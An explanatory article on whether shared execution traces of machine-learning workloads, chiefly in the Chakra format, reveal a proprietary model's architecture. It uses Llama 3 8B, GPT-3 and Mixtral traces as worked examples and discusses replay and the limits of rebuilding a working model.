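# Can execution traces of machine-learning workloads give away a proprietary model?

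## What is an execution trace, and why do companies share them?

An execution trace records the operations a machine-learning model performs while it runs, including their sizes, their order and the dependencies between them. Engineers use traces to learn why a training job runs slowly and to test new hardware on realistic workloads. Companies that build large models often buy their chips, switches and network cards from other companies, so many of the people who could use a trace work outside the company that recorded it. Sharing the trace gives them a detailed description of how the model runs. The designers of the main trace format have contradicted themselves on whether it also gives them the model.

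A model has an architecture and weights. The architecture is the type, number and size of its layers and how they connect. The weights are the numbers the model learns during training, billions of them in a large language model. They give the model its abilities, so a freshly initialised model can do nothing useful even though its architecture is complete.

### Operators, kernels and collectives

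Developers write a model as a program in a framework such as PyTorch. When the program runs, the framework breaks it into operators, which are steps of computation such as a matrix multiplication. Operators read and write tensors, which are arrays of numbers whose dimensions are called their shape. The CPU, or host, runs the program, and the GPU does the heavy arithmetic. For each operator, the CPU queues one or more kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU, and continues without waiting for them to finish.

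AMD's engineering guide *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* (2026) follows one convolution, a layer that slides small filters across an image, from a single line of Python to the kernel that does the multiplying. PyTorch passes the call to its tensor library, which calls a wrapper around AMD's routines (or NVIDIA's, on an NVIDIA machine), and those routines queue the kernel. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and typically runs more kernels than the forward pass.

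Large models need many GPUs at once, and engineers divide the work among them in several ways. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers and feeds the training batch through in small portions called microbatches. Expert parallelism places the expert sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Such a model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of its many experts.

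The GPUs then have to exchange data. Pipeline parallelism mostly needs point-to-point messages from one stage to the next. The other schemes rely on collectives, communication steps in which a group of GPUs exchange or combine data. In an all-reduce, every GPU contributes numbers and receives the combined result. In an all-gather, every GPU collects the pieces the others hold. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends a different piece to each of the others, which is how tokens reach their experts.

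The choice of parallelism scheme greatly changes what each GPU does. Sridharan, Badea and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Chakra*, counted the operations per GPU while training a 5-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on eight GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU performed 6,144 attention operations and 18,816 all-gathers, and sent no point-to-point messages. Under pipeline parallelism, each performed 768 attention operations, an eighth as many, which is consistent with each GPU running only an eighth of the layers. There were 136 point-to-point messages and no all-gathers.

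### Code, weights, timeline, trace

Source code is the program text, including branches that a particular run never takes, while an execution trace records only the steps that ran. A raw trace can still contain some of the names developers used in their code. AMD explains that host events in a PyTorch profile come with call stacks that lead back to the Python code. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.profiler.profiler* documents a setting that records the hierarchy of a model's modules, including function names, for models in PyTorch's TorchScript form.

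A weights file contains the values of a model's weights, which the trace in AMD's example omits. The profiler lists two inputs to a convolution: an activation of shape [5, 64, 56, 56] and a filter of shape [64, 64, 3, 3]. From the filter's shape, a reader can tell that it has 36,864 weights (64 × 64 × 3 × 3) and how they are arranged.

An execution trace records the dependencies between a workload's operations. A profiler trace shows when each kernel started, how long it ran and in which queue, but by itself it holds no dependencies. If kernel B starts right after kernel A, B may need A's output, or it may simply have been next in the queue. The difference matters little when looking for idle gaps, but simulating the same job on a faster network requires the dependencies, because every start time will shift and only the dependencies determine which operations can overlap.

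### The Chakra format

Several frameworks can produce execution traces, each in its own format. Chakra is an attempt at a common format. Meta led the effort with the Georgia Institute of Technology from early 2023. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed benchmarks, then adopted it. The Chakra working group now has more than 40 members, including NVIDIA, AMD, Meta and HPE.

A Chakra trace is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by one-way links that never form a loop. Each node stands for an operation and each link for a dependency. The 2026 version of the format has these main fields:

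| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | A unique number and a readable label for the operation |
| Type | Computation, memory access or communication |
| Control dependencies | The operations that must come first because, for example, one function calls another |
| Data dependencies | The operations whose output this one needs |
| Inputs and outputs | Each tensor's identifier, shape and data type (16-bit floating point, for instance), with its memory layout and size in bytes |
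| Start time and duration | Optional timings, in microseconds |
| Communication details | The kind of collective, the group of GPUs that take part and the tensors they exchange |
| Attributes | Anything else that the person recording the trace wants to add |

The original format, described in *Chakra* (Sridharan, Heo and colleagues, 2023), was sparser. It required only an identifier, a name, a type, a list of parent nodes and a set of free-form attributes. Any other information, including shapes and durations, went in the attributes.

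How much a trace reveals still depends largely on the sender. Sridharan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that compute nodes may show more or less detail "according to proprietary needs". Their attributes can include kernel names, launch parameters and arguments, enough for complete re-execution. In traces of mixture-of-experts models answering queries, the working group has used attributes to store how many tokens each expert received. Because a Chakra trace can contain anything from a bare outline to a nearly complete record of the run, any general promise about what such traces reveal should be treated with caution.

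Each GPU normally gets its own trace, so a job on 128 GPUs produces 128 traces. The communication groups show how the traces fit together. For example, if a node in one trace belongs to an all-reduce over GPUs 0 to 7, the traces for the other seven GPUs contain matching nodes. For very large workloads, the traces can reach several gigabytes.

### Merging PyTorch's two records

PyTorch produces the data for this graph as two records, and Heo's tutorial *Chakra* lists what each one lacks. The host record comes from a component called the execution trace observer. It lists the operators that the CPU ran, their inputs and outputs, and their control and data dependencies, but it has no durations or information on GPU kernels. The second record comes from Kineto, the part of PyTorch's profiler that collects GPU activity (on NVIDIA hardware, through NVIDIA's CUPTI library). It contains the kernels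 and their timings but no explicit dependencies. Heo's table also lists tensor shapes as missing from this record, although the profiler will add them to the host-side events if the user turns on that option.

A tool called the trace linker joins the Kineto and observer records. According to Heo, it sorts Kineto's events by time and the observer's by identifier, then pairs them by operator name. The Chakra developers have since changed PyTorch so that both records share identifiers, which makes the pairing easier. The linker then ties each kernel to the host operator that launched it. It adds a data dependency where one kernel writes a tensor that another reads, and a synchronisation dependency where the program forces the CPU or a GPU queue to wait. A converter checks that the result contains no loops, removes redundant links and writes it in the Chakra format.

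The merged graph combines the shapes and dependencies from the host record with the kernels and timings from the device record, so a recipient learns more from it than from either record alone. Replay, which means running the listed operators again to reproduce the workload's performance, needs only the host record.

### Before and after execution

Everything so far concerns post-execution traces, which are recorded during a real run. Each one is specific to the way the engineers divided the model over their GPUs and to the kernels chosen for that hardware. Meta, which said in 2023 that it collected traces from its production servers every day, gave this as a main difficulty, because a trace from one system may not simulate accurately on another with a different GPU or network.

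A pre-execution trace describes a workload before it is tied to a particular machine, so a hardware designer can use it to try different ways of dividing up the work. Flint, one of the tools that make these traces, captures the graph that PyTorch's compiler builds from the model's source code and converts it to Chakra. Other tools build the graph from a description of the model. Pre-execution traces are the more portable kind, but they are also closer to the design that the owner may want to protect, because a trace without machine details describes mostly the model. In both the 2023 and the 2026 paper, the Chakra developers write that traces from this stage "closely resemble the model itself", with annotations added.

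### Why hardware makers want them

A company designing a chip or a network switch needs to know what workloads the product will handle in a few years, and many of those workloads belong to other companies. Public benchmarks such as MLPerf change slowly, and cloud companies have been reluctant to share details of their models. According to Sridharan and colleagues, cloud companies often send selected partners a spreadsheet of representative model parameters (presumably settings such as layer sizes, rather than weights) under a non-disclosure agreement. The partners still struggle to reproduce the exact workload. Vendors without such an agreement rely on public benchmarks and risk tuning their products to a handful of cases.

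Traces do seem to help. The 2026 paper describes a vendor that used replay to find communication steps that could run in parallel, which doubled the performance of those collectives. In another case, engineers used a trace made by hand to send the traffic pattern of a mixture-of-experts model through a physical network of four switches. All-reduce and all-to-all each ran well alone, but when the two were interleaved, the network's congestion control throttled the many small all-to-all flows and some finished late. Keysight's *From Traces to Test* argues that conventional synthetic traffic would have missed the problem. Keysight makes test equipment and sells the emulator used in this test, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because random traffic does not contain the pattern that caused the problem.

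According to the same article, the largest cloud companies guard their real workload traces. MLCommons opened a public library of traces in 2026, but its first traces came from machines at Georgia Tech and HPE running models including GPT-3, Llama, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, whose architectures were already published. Releasing those traces put no secret design at risk, so the library is weak evidence that a company could safely release traces of a model whose design is secret.

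### What the project has promised

In the introduction to the 2023 paper, Sridharan and colleagues write that execution traces encode the dimensions and dependencies of operators "while not revealing model or dataset details". In section 4, however, they advise caution about sharing production traces because "it would be possible to reconstruct the original model", which could spread proprietary information widely. To avoid this, their approach was to train a generator on real traces and share its output instead. A poster by Heo, Sridharan and colleagues, in *Chakra*, lists among the project's motivations that companies cannot share execution traces because of intellectual property.

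The section 4 warning is gone from the 2026 paper. Sridharan and colleagues now say the format supports joint design work without exposing proprietary model or dataset details, but they report no experiment that would address the earlier concern. They also cite LayerDAG, a system that generates artificial traces, as a way of "protecting intellectual property from trace release", which implies that releasing a real trace can expose intellectual property. The working group's own page, MLCommons' *Chakra*, has the same tension. It describes future sharing with vendors "with or without NDAs", but also lists trace obfuscation among the things still to be built.

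Four of the assurances about what traces keep private do not explicitly mention model architecture. In its announcement of the 2026 paper, MLCommons said that traces do not expose model weights, datasets or proprietary source code. Georgia Tech's assurance covered code and data, and quoted Tushar Krishna, who co-chairs the working group, comparing a trace to a map of a city's traffic rather than the blueprints of its buildings. Coutinho's slides, *MLCommons Chakra*, promised execution information "without model params/secrets", where "secrets" may be meant to include architecture. Keysight named weights and data, and in the next sentence called the trace a "portable behavioral fingerprint". When MLCommons launched the project in 2023, however, it named architectures alongside code and models as the proprietary things that companies find difficult to share.

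The promise about weights looks right for an ordinary trace, because the format describes a tensor by its shape, type, size and location and has no field for the whole array of numbers inside. But Krishna's comparison to a traffic map understates how much a trace can reveal about architecture. A detailed execution trace lists the dimensions of every tensor and the links between operators, as if a traffic map also listed the dimensions of every building and the doors between them.

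*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark outside the Chakra project that also relies on shared traces, is more cautious. It warns that profiling data can reveal operator sequences, cluster topology and configuration choices that organisations consider proprietary, even when the model itself is open. Contributors who cannot share a trace may send only the computed performance figures, but then nobody else can check them.

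### Three degrees of loss

The 2023 warning does not define "reconstruct the original model", and the definition matters because an owner could lose three quite different things.

Identification means picking the model out of a list of known candidates. For example, a recipient who has the published designs of Llama and Mixtral compares the trace with each and finds the match. This could embarrass a company that has quietly built its product on someone else's open model, but the recipient learns no new design.

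Reconstruction means working out an architecture that was not on any list: the number of layers, their sizes, how they connect, and any component the owner invented. Sridharan and colleagues probably meant this, since their traces contained no weights to recover. Reconstruction can also partly succeed, for instance by getting the layer sizes right but missing the function applied between two layers.

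A functional copy is a model that behaves like the original. It needs trained weights as well as an architecture, because even an exact reconstruction of the architecture would produce gibberish with random weights. Anyone who wants a functional copy would have to steal the weights some other way or train new ones.

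## Which parts of an architecture can be read directly from a full trace?

Anyone who has a complete trace of an ordinary language model, meaning the merged PyTorch record with nothing removed or renamed, can work out most of the model's architecture with simple arithmetic. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe the host side of that record in *Mystique*. They built a tool at Meta that replays production traces as benchmarks, so they needed every detail that affects how an operator runs. Besides names, shapes, types and dependencies, PyTorch records each operator's schema (its formal definition, with argument types) and the value of every non-tensor argument.

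### Names

Most operators are named after the mathematics they perform, so a softmax or a matrix multiplication appears under that name or an obvious abbreviation. The kind of normalisation (a step that keeps a layer's numbers in a steady range) is also easy to identify. Layer normalisation has its own operator. RMS normalisation, the version Llama uses, either has its own operator or appears as a short sequence of squaring, averaging, taking a reciprocal square root and multiplying.

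Kernel names add some detail about the implementation. In AMD's convolution example, the GPU runs a kernel called igemm_fwd_gtcx2_nhwc. The "gemm" stands for matrix multiplication, "fwd" for the forward pass, and "nhwc" for the order of the image's dimensions in memory.

Custom operators are harder to judge. Developers write them to speed up a standard step or add a new building block, so they are likely to include a company's own inventions. The trace contains each operator's name, inputs and outputs, but not its code. From an operator named "sparse_router", a recipient would learn roughly what it was for and how large it was, but would still have to guess the formula.

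### Shapes: the example of Llama 3 8B

Tensor shapes reveal the most about an architecture. AMD's *Tensor shape metadata in PyTorch profiler traces in TraceLens* (2026) tells engineers that shapes "let you match trace events to model architecture", and anyone who receives the trace can use them the same way.

Meta's Llama 3 8B is a good test case because its design is public. It is a transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of identically shaped layers. Each layer has an attention block, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks consist mainly of multiplications by weight matrices.

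Suppose a recipient has a trace of one forward pass on a single GPU and looks only at the shapes. Each large multiplication has two inputs, one of which varies in size with the amount of text. The other has a fixed size, and no earlier operator in the trace produced it, so it must be a weight matrix. Four such matrices recur in the same order. The last column below shows the part of each matrix that one GPU holds when eight GPUs share the layer.

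| Weight matrix | Shape | Weights | Shape on one of eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query, key and value | 4,096 × 6,144 | 25,165,824 | 4,096 × 768 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 512 × 4,096 |
| Feed-forward: gate and up | 4,096 × 28,672 | 117,440,512 | 4,096 × 3,584 |
| Feed-forward: down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58,720,256 | 1,792 × 4,096 |
| One layer | | 218,103,808 | |

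Each block takes in and outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so that is the model's width. The first matrix turns them into 6,144. Attention uses a query, a key and a value for each token, and software often combines the three matrices that compute them into a single matrix. The output matrix takes in 4,096 numbers, which is also the total width of the queries. That leaves 2,048 of the 6,144 for keys and values, or 1,024 each.

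Attention works in parallel units called heads, and their number can be read from the inputs to the attention operator between the two multiplications. The matrix sizes alone are not enough, because 32 heads of 128 numbers fit them as well as 64 heads of 64. The operator's query input has 32 heads of 128 numbers, while its key and value inputs each have 8 heads of 128. Four query heads therefore share each key and value head, a design called grouped-query attention that saves memory.

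In the feed-forward block, the third matrix produces 28,672 numbers but the fourth takes in only 14,336, so some step in between must halve the count. This is typical of a gated design, in which one half of the numbers scales the other half.

The pattern occurs 32 times in the forward pass, each time with different weight matrices, so the model has 32 layers, and their matrices contain 6,979,321,856 weights. Before the first layer, the model looks up each token in a 128,256 × 4,096 table, which has one row per token in its vocabulary. After the last layer, another matrix of that size turns the result into a score for every possible next token. The table and this matrix together contain 1,050,673,152 weights. The normalisation steps use 65 vectors of 4,096 numbers, two in each layer and one at the end, which adds 266,240. The total is 8,030,261,248 parameters, which is why the model's name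 includes "8B".

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward dimension of 14,336, 32 attention heads and 8 key/value heads. All five values match the trace. The paper rounds the vocabulary size to 128,000, but the trace gives the exact figure of 128,256, which also appears in PyTorch's definition of the model.

The recipient can also check whether the two vocabulary matrices are separate. A Chakra trace gives each tensor a storage identifier, so a shared matrix would appear as two uses of the same memory. The configurations in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) show that Llama 3.1 8B has two matrices, while the smaller Llama 3.2 models use one for both input and output. If Llama 3 8B used a single matrix, its parameter count would fall to 7,504,924,672.

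Shapes can distinguish less familiar designs too. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, lists the dimensions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, but its attention first compresses these to 1,536 for the queries and 512 for the keys and values, then expands them for 128 heads. Llama 3 has no such compression step. A reader who knows DeepSeek's technique, multi-head latent attention, would recognise it from these sizes. Someone with a trace from before the technique was published could still have seen the narrow matrices and where they sat, without having a name for the design.

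### Models divided over many GPUs

With eight-way tensor parallelism, someone who read one GPU's trace without accounting for the split would count 27,262,976 weights in a layer, an eighth of the true number. The width of 4,096 appears unchanged because each GPU still processes full-width tokens. The other dimensions appear eight times smaller, as in the last column of the table.

The trace also contains the number needed to recover the full dimensions, which is the size of the GPU group recorded for the layer's collectives. PyTorch's execution trace observer writes the configuration of every group into the trace when recording starts. If the group has eight GPUs, multiplying by eight turns 768 back into 6,144, 512 into 4,096, 3,584 into 28,672 and 1,792 into 14,336. If the software also splits the vocabulary, each GPU holds 16,032 rows, for a total of 128,256.

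Multiplying one GPU's share by the number of GPUs can give the wrong total, though. Llama 3 8B has eight key/value heads, one for each of eight GPUs. If it had only four, the software would probably copy them so that every GPU had one, and multiplying by eight would count each head twice. Pipeline parallelism can cause a similar error. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 16 pipeline stages and removed one layer from the first stage and one from the last to balance the load. A middle stage would therefore have eight layers, and a recipient with only that stage's trace would estimate 128 layers for a model that has 126. With traces from the first and last stages as well, the recipient could correct the estimate.

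In training, the same layer also runs once for every microbatch, so a recipient has to separate repeated layers from repeated microbatches. Tensor identifiers make this easy, because a new layer uses new weights while a new microbatch reuses the old ones. The total operation counts alone can also be enough to work out the number of layers. Each microbatch requires 12 matrix multiplications (four forward and eight backward) and two attention operations per standard layer, plus three multiplications for the output vocabulary matrix. Sridharan and colleagues counted 36,960 matrix multiplications and 6,144 attention operations per GPU for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 under 32-way tensor parallelism. At two attention operations per pass, that is 3,072 passes through a layer, which account for 36,864 of the multiplications. The remaining 96 multiplications, at three per microbatch, correspond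 to 32 microbatches. Dividing 3,072 passes by 32 microbatches gives 96 layers, which matches GPT-3's published depth.

One of their traces, labelled Llama 3 70B, has 49,536 matrix multiplications and 8,192 attention operations. The same calculation gives 128 microbatches and 32 layers, whereas the published model has 80 layers. The researchers presumably removed layers so that the model would train on eight GPUs, in which case the trace reveals the actual layer count and the label is misleading.

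A full trace can also reveal how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens. Sridharan and colleagues illustrate their per-expert token counts with the list [1, 2, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4]. The list has eight entries, so the model has eight experts. The counts add up to 12, and the test input had six tokens, so each token would have gone to two experts. That is the published setting for Mixtral, the model they ran.

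### Connections

Two architectures can have the same matrices but connect them differently. In Llama, a skip connection adds each block's input to its output. In the trace, this is an addition with two inputs, one of which has the same identifier as the tensor that entered the block. Some other transformers run attention and feed-forward side by side on the same input, instead of feeding the result of one into the other. Both designs can have the same number of weights, so a recipient needs the dependencies between operations to tell them apart.

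Tensor identifiers are a better guide to the architecture than the general dependency links. *Flint* (Yoo, Man and colleagues, 2026) discusses a form of data parallelism that stores each layer's weights in pieces and gathers them when needed. To save memory, its original implementation makes each gathering step wait for the previous layer's computation, although no data passes between them. Treating that link as part of the architecture would add a connection that does not exist. In the Mixtral 8x22B trace that Sridharan and colleagues analysed, most nodes had between 10 and 500 data-dependency parents, whereas an addition in the model needs two. The raw graph would need a lot of pruning before it looked like an architecture diagram.

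### Precision and settings

The data type of each tensor shows which parts of a model run in 16-bit numbers and which in 8-bit or 32-bit ones. Companies put considerable effort into lowering precision without harming quality, so these choices may be worth keeping secret even when the rest of the design is conventional.

If a trace doesn't record the number type used in a transfer, the transfer's size can help identify it. Sridharan and colleagues replayed the communication of a 43-billion-parameter GPT model on 32 GPUs. The largest reduce-scatters, which combine numbers and leave each GPU with one portion of the result, carried 9.0 gigabytes of 32-bit numbers. The largest all-gathers carried exactly half as much data. Training software typically uses reduce-scatters to combine the gradients (the calculated changes to the weights) and all-gathers to redistribute the updated weights, so it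 probably sent the weights as 16-bit numbers. At four bytes each, 9.0 gigabytes is about 2.4 billion gradients (taking a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes). Sixteen GPUs held one copy of the model, which makes about 39 billion weights, most of the published total. The other 4 billion may be in the vocabulary matrices.

A full trace can also record the values of non-tensor arguments, which are easy to overlook because there are so few of them. Tutorial slides from ASTRA-sim, a simulator that reads Chakra traces, reproduce a PyTorch host trace in which every node has a list of values next to its shapes and types. The list gives only an identifier for each tensor, but it gives the actual value of each number or true/false setting. In Llama 3 8B, these settings include the small constant that prevents division by zero during normalisation (0.00001 in PyTorch's definition), the dropout rate, and the switch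 that stops a token from attending to later ones.

If the trace covers the step that updates the weights, these values can include the optimiser's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. A recipient would then have a small part of the training recipe as well as the architecture.

A trace can miss some settings because the model uses them only before recording starts. For example, Llama encodes each token's position by rotating parts of the query and key by angles that depend on a base value of 500,000. Implementations often calculate the table of rotations when the model loads, so a trace recorded later would contain the table's shape but not the base value.

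### Call stacks and leftover code

The links between operators and their callers show how the developers organised the program at the level of operators. An option in PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020) adds the source file and line number. File and function names can reveal a project's code name, or the purpose of a component whose shapes look ordinary. They can also save the recipient from having to deduce what a component does, as when a function is called "router".

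When PyTorch's observer finishes a trace, it also copies the kernel source files that PyTorch's compiler has generated into a folder beside the trace file. These files contain readable code for parts of the model, including the formulas, though not the developers' own source code. MLCommons' assurance that traces do not expose proprietary source code may be true of the trace file, but a sender who shares the whole directory also shares the generated code.

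### How faster execution blurs the record

The account so far fits eager mode best, in which PyTorch runs a model one operator at a time and the trace follows the program closely. Sridharan and colleagues say they designed the original capture method mainly for this mode. Companies often use faster ways of running models in production, and some of these produce less detailed traces.

A compiler can fuse several small operators into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that PyTorch's traces did not show what a fused operator contained. In Llama, fusion could hide the normalisation, the addition in the skip connection and the function applied to the gate. The large matrix multiplications are less likely to disappear. Yoo and colleagues compared graphs captured from PyTorch's compiler with traces from real runs, and the numbers of matrix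 multiplications, attention operations and collectives largely matched. Most differences were in miscellaneous small operations.

Much of what fusion hides can also be recovered. PyTorch's compiler often names a fused kernel after the operations it merged, and the folder of generated code contains the kernel itself. PyTorch has a debugging tool that maps the compiler's kernels back to the original operations. If a sender included that tool's output with the trace, fusion would hide very little.

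Compilation and hardware also affect how many steps a trace shows. Yoo and colleagues note that PyTorch may run attention as one fused operator or break it into simple operations such as additions and multiplications, depending on the device. On a GPU, one matrix multiplication can become two kernels, the second to add up partial results, so counting kernels is less reliable than counting operators.

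A trace sometimes records an operator without its shapes. AMD explains that PyTorch records shapes only for operations that pass through its dispatcher, the component that chooses an implementation for each operator. Kernels written in the Triton language usually bypass the dispatcher unless their developers register them, and FlashInfer, a library of fast inference kernels, has turned registration off to save time. Backward-pass events also lack shapes, but a sequence number links each one to its forward operator, which normally has them. A recipient can often infer the other missing shapes from neighbouring operators, because each operator's output has to fit the input of the next.

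Custom operators hide larger parts of the architecture. Liang and colleagues could replay 99.6% of the operators in a production speech-recognition model, but these accounted for only 75.7% of its running time. Custom operators took up most of the remaining time, and a single one can contain an entire recurrent network. An outsider could probably replay less, because Meta's engineers had the code for the custom operators they did replay.

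CUDA graphs, NVIDIA's pre-recorded sequences of GPU kernels, can remove most of the host record. The software records a sequence once, and afterwards the CPU starts all of it with a single call, so a trace of a later step has one launch instead of hundreds of operators with their shapes. The GPU timeline can still list the kernels and their durations. Inference servers such as vLLM use these graphs when generating text, so a trace from a live service may reveal much less than a training trace of the same model. If the trace includes the original recording of the graph, the operators should still be in it.

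### What even a full trace lacks

The largest omission from a full trace is the values of the weights, of which the Llama example has 8,030,261,248. Liang and colleagues fill most tensors with random numbers when they replay a trace, because the speed of most operators does not depend on the values.

The trace also omits the training data. The input's shape gives the number of sequences in a batch and their length, but not the text. Liang and colleagues had this problem with recommendation models, which look up items in large tables. The pattern of lookups affects the speed, but the trace did not contain it, so they had to substitute typical values from Meta's production systems. Meta's model card reports that Llama 3 8B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on data that included over 10 million human-annotated examples. A trace does not show where this data came from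 or how Meta filtered it.

A full trace shows only the vocabulary size of the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. The recipient knows there are 128,256 entries but not which piece of text each one stands for. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta took 100,000 tokens from an existing tokenizer and added 28,000 to better support languages other than English. The vocabulary size would be the same if Meta had added 28,000 other tokens.

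A trace also can't reveal most of the training recipe. It usually covers one iteration, so it might show the learning rate at that moment but not how the rate changed over the run. Llama 3's training data was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, and no tensor shape depends on those percentages. A normal trace also wouldn't show that Meta tried finishing the training with a small amount of high-quality mathematics and code, which raised the 8B model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems by 24.0% and 6.4%. Meta credits Llama 3's improvement over its predecessors mainly to better data and larger-scale training, and describes the architecture as standard, so the trace of a model like this reveals the less valuable part of the work.

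Some design choices appear only in tensor values. For example, Meta packs several documents into one training sequence and uses a mask to stop tokens from attending to other documents. A trace might show the mask's existence and size, but not which tokens it blocks. Tensor shapes also cannot distinguish models that share an architecture. Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimensions as Llama 3 8B but adjusts the position rotations differently for longer texts, so a recipient who knew the exact design might still be unable to tell which of the two was running.

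A trace also omits any code that did not run. Liang and colleagues usually record a single iteration because a model's trace changes little between iterations. That works for Llama, where every token passes through every layer. In a model that handles both text and images, a text-only run would leave out the image encoder, and an inference trace of any model leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser. A mixture-of-experts model may skip the multiplications for an expert that receives no tokens, as happened with four of the eight experts in the example above. Several traces from different inputs would give a recipient a better chance of seeing every branch.

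## Can a trace be turned back into a working model?

Someone who receives a full trace of a standard transformer could probably write a program with the same architecture, though its weights would be untrained. No published study appears to have rebuilt a trainable model from a shared Chakra trace. Sridharan and colleagues describe analysing, replaying and simulating traces, and *LM-SimBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that simulate training, describes Chakra in similar terms. The lack of a published attempt is only weak evidence that rebuilding is hard, because most researchers who work with traces already have the model's code and so have little reason to try.

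### From recorded operators to a program

The recipient first has to decide which operators to keep and in what order to run them. PyTorch numbers the nodes as they execute, so sorting by number gives the order. But many nodes describe the same work at different levels. A linear layer, for example, appears as one operator with two children, a transpose and a combined multiply-and-add, and running all three would do the work twice. Liang and colleagues keep the parent and skip its children. For a custom operator, a recipient might instead skip the parent and keep its children, because if the operator calls standard operators internally, they could reveal part of the missing formula.

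Tensor identifiers then show how to connect the operators. Llama's gated feed-forward block is an example. The program applies a smooth curve called SiLU to one half of the 28,672 numbers before that half scales the other. A Chakra trace can record where each tensor begins within a block of memory, so the recipient can tell the half that starts at position 0 from the half that starts at 14,336. Following the identifiers gives the formula for the whole block:

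output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

Here x is the block's input, each W is a weight matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. If the software fused SiLU and this multiplication into one operator, the trace might not show which half goes through SiLU. This hardly matters to someone training new weights, because the two halves are interchangeable before training. Someone who had obtained the original weights separately would need to pick the correct half, but there are only two to try.

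The recipient also has to separate the weights from the other data the model uses. Liang and colleagues call a tensor external if no operator in the trace produced it. External tensors include the weights, the input batch and any constants that the program calculated before recording began, such as Llama's table of position rotations. In a training trace, the optimiser updates the weights but not the constants, so the recipient can usually tell them apart, although weights that the developers froze would still look like constants. An inference trace has no optimiser. Comparing two runs with inputs of different lengths would identify the batch, but the recipient might have to guess about some of the other tensors.

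A training trace also contains the backward pass, which the recipient can usually delete because PyTorch can derive it from the forward pass. The backward pass is easy to find because PyTorch runs it on a separate CPU thread. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. A careless recipient could mistake the repeated operators for extra layers, but the reused weights identify them as repeats, as with microbatches. Developers also sometimes block or alter a gradient on purpose. If the recipient missed this, the rebuilt model would calculate the right outputs but learn differently.

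The remaining trace is a long list of operations that reproduces one run. To turn it into a usable model, the recipient would have to replace Llama's 32 repeated blocks with one layer definition that the program uses 32 times, each time with different weights. The recipient would also have to replace some of the recorded sizes with variables, and it may be unclear which ones. If the recorded text was 4,096 tokens long, for example, a 4,096 in the trace could be either the length of the text or the width of the model. A second trace with a different text length, or some knowledge of transformers, would resolve this.

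The last step is to set the values of the weights, and the trace contains almost nothing that helps with this. It doesn't even show how the developers chose the random starting values, because that happens before recording begins. PyTorch's trace observer seems to have an option to save the contents of integer tensors, which appears in the tests for a code change on GitCode. Most weights are not integers, but token IDs are, so a sender who turned this option on might disclose some of the input text.

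### Replay at Meta

Replaying a trace comes closest to testing these steps. Liang and colleagues' tool, Mystique, reads each operator's schema and compiles it into a function that PyTorch can call. It creates the external tensors in advance and passes the others from operator to operator, as in the original run. For jobs on several GPUs, it also recreates the groups that take part in each collective operation. It uses a profiler trace to put each kernel in its original queue, so that computation and communication overlap as before.

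The result is a single PyTorch program with the order, arguments and links hard-coded. It is a fair first draft of the model, but it repeats the recorded backward operators instead of deriving them, and it has no reusable layers.

The researchers tested Mystique on four workloads: a stack of 20 linear layers, the image classifier ResNet18, and two of Meta's production models, one for speech recognition and one for recommendations. The table gives the time in milliseconds for one training iteration on a single GPU. The third column leaves out the operators that Mystique could not replay.

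| Workload | Original | Original, replayable operators only | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| ResNet18 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| Speech recognition | 316.3 | 239.3 | 229.1 |
| Recommendation | 65.9 | 59.9 | 58.4 |

Liang and colleagues report errors of 2.5% to 9.8% relative to the third column, but the speech replay was 28% shorter than the full iteration, mainly because it lacked the custom operators. Mystique also skipped every fused operator.

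On one GPU, the replays also came close to the originals in GPU utilisation, memory bandwidth and power use. On 64 GPUs, a larger version of the recommendation model took 102.5 milliseconds per iteration and its replay took 113.1. The replay used 10% less power and 13% less memory bandwidth. That is accurate enough for many hardware tests, and Intel, NVIDIA and AMD have used Mystique's benchmarks in their own studies.

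### Why the right speed does not mean the right function

Mystique's treatment of fused operators shows that matching a model's speed is weak evidence of matching its function. In one of Meta's most popular production models, fused operators were the second most common type but took the least GPU time, so leaving them out barely changed the speed. Yet fused operators can contain the activation functions between matrix multiplications. Without an activation function between them, two matrix multiplications are equivalent to one, since W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x. A network without its activation functions could therefore run at nearly the right speed but be unable to learn most of what the original had learned.

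Random data hides wiring mistakes for the same reason. A program that swapped two tensors of the same shape, or took a skip connection from the wrong layer, would usually run just as fast. To check that the copy computes the same function as the original, one would have to run both with the same weights and inputs and compare their outputs. The recipient of a trace can't make this comparison because they have neither the original weights nor the original outputs.

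The recipient could do a better check by recording a trace of the rebuilt program and comparing it with the original trace node by node. This would catch a missing activation function or a wrong connection if the original trace recorded that part of the model. It would miss a wrong value that the program used only before recording, such as the base of Llama's position rotations.

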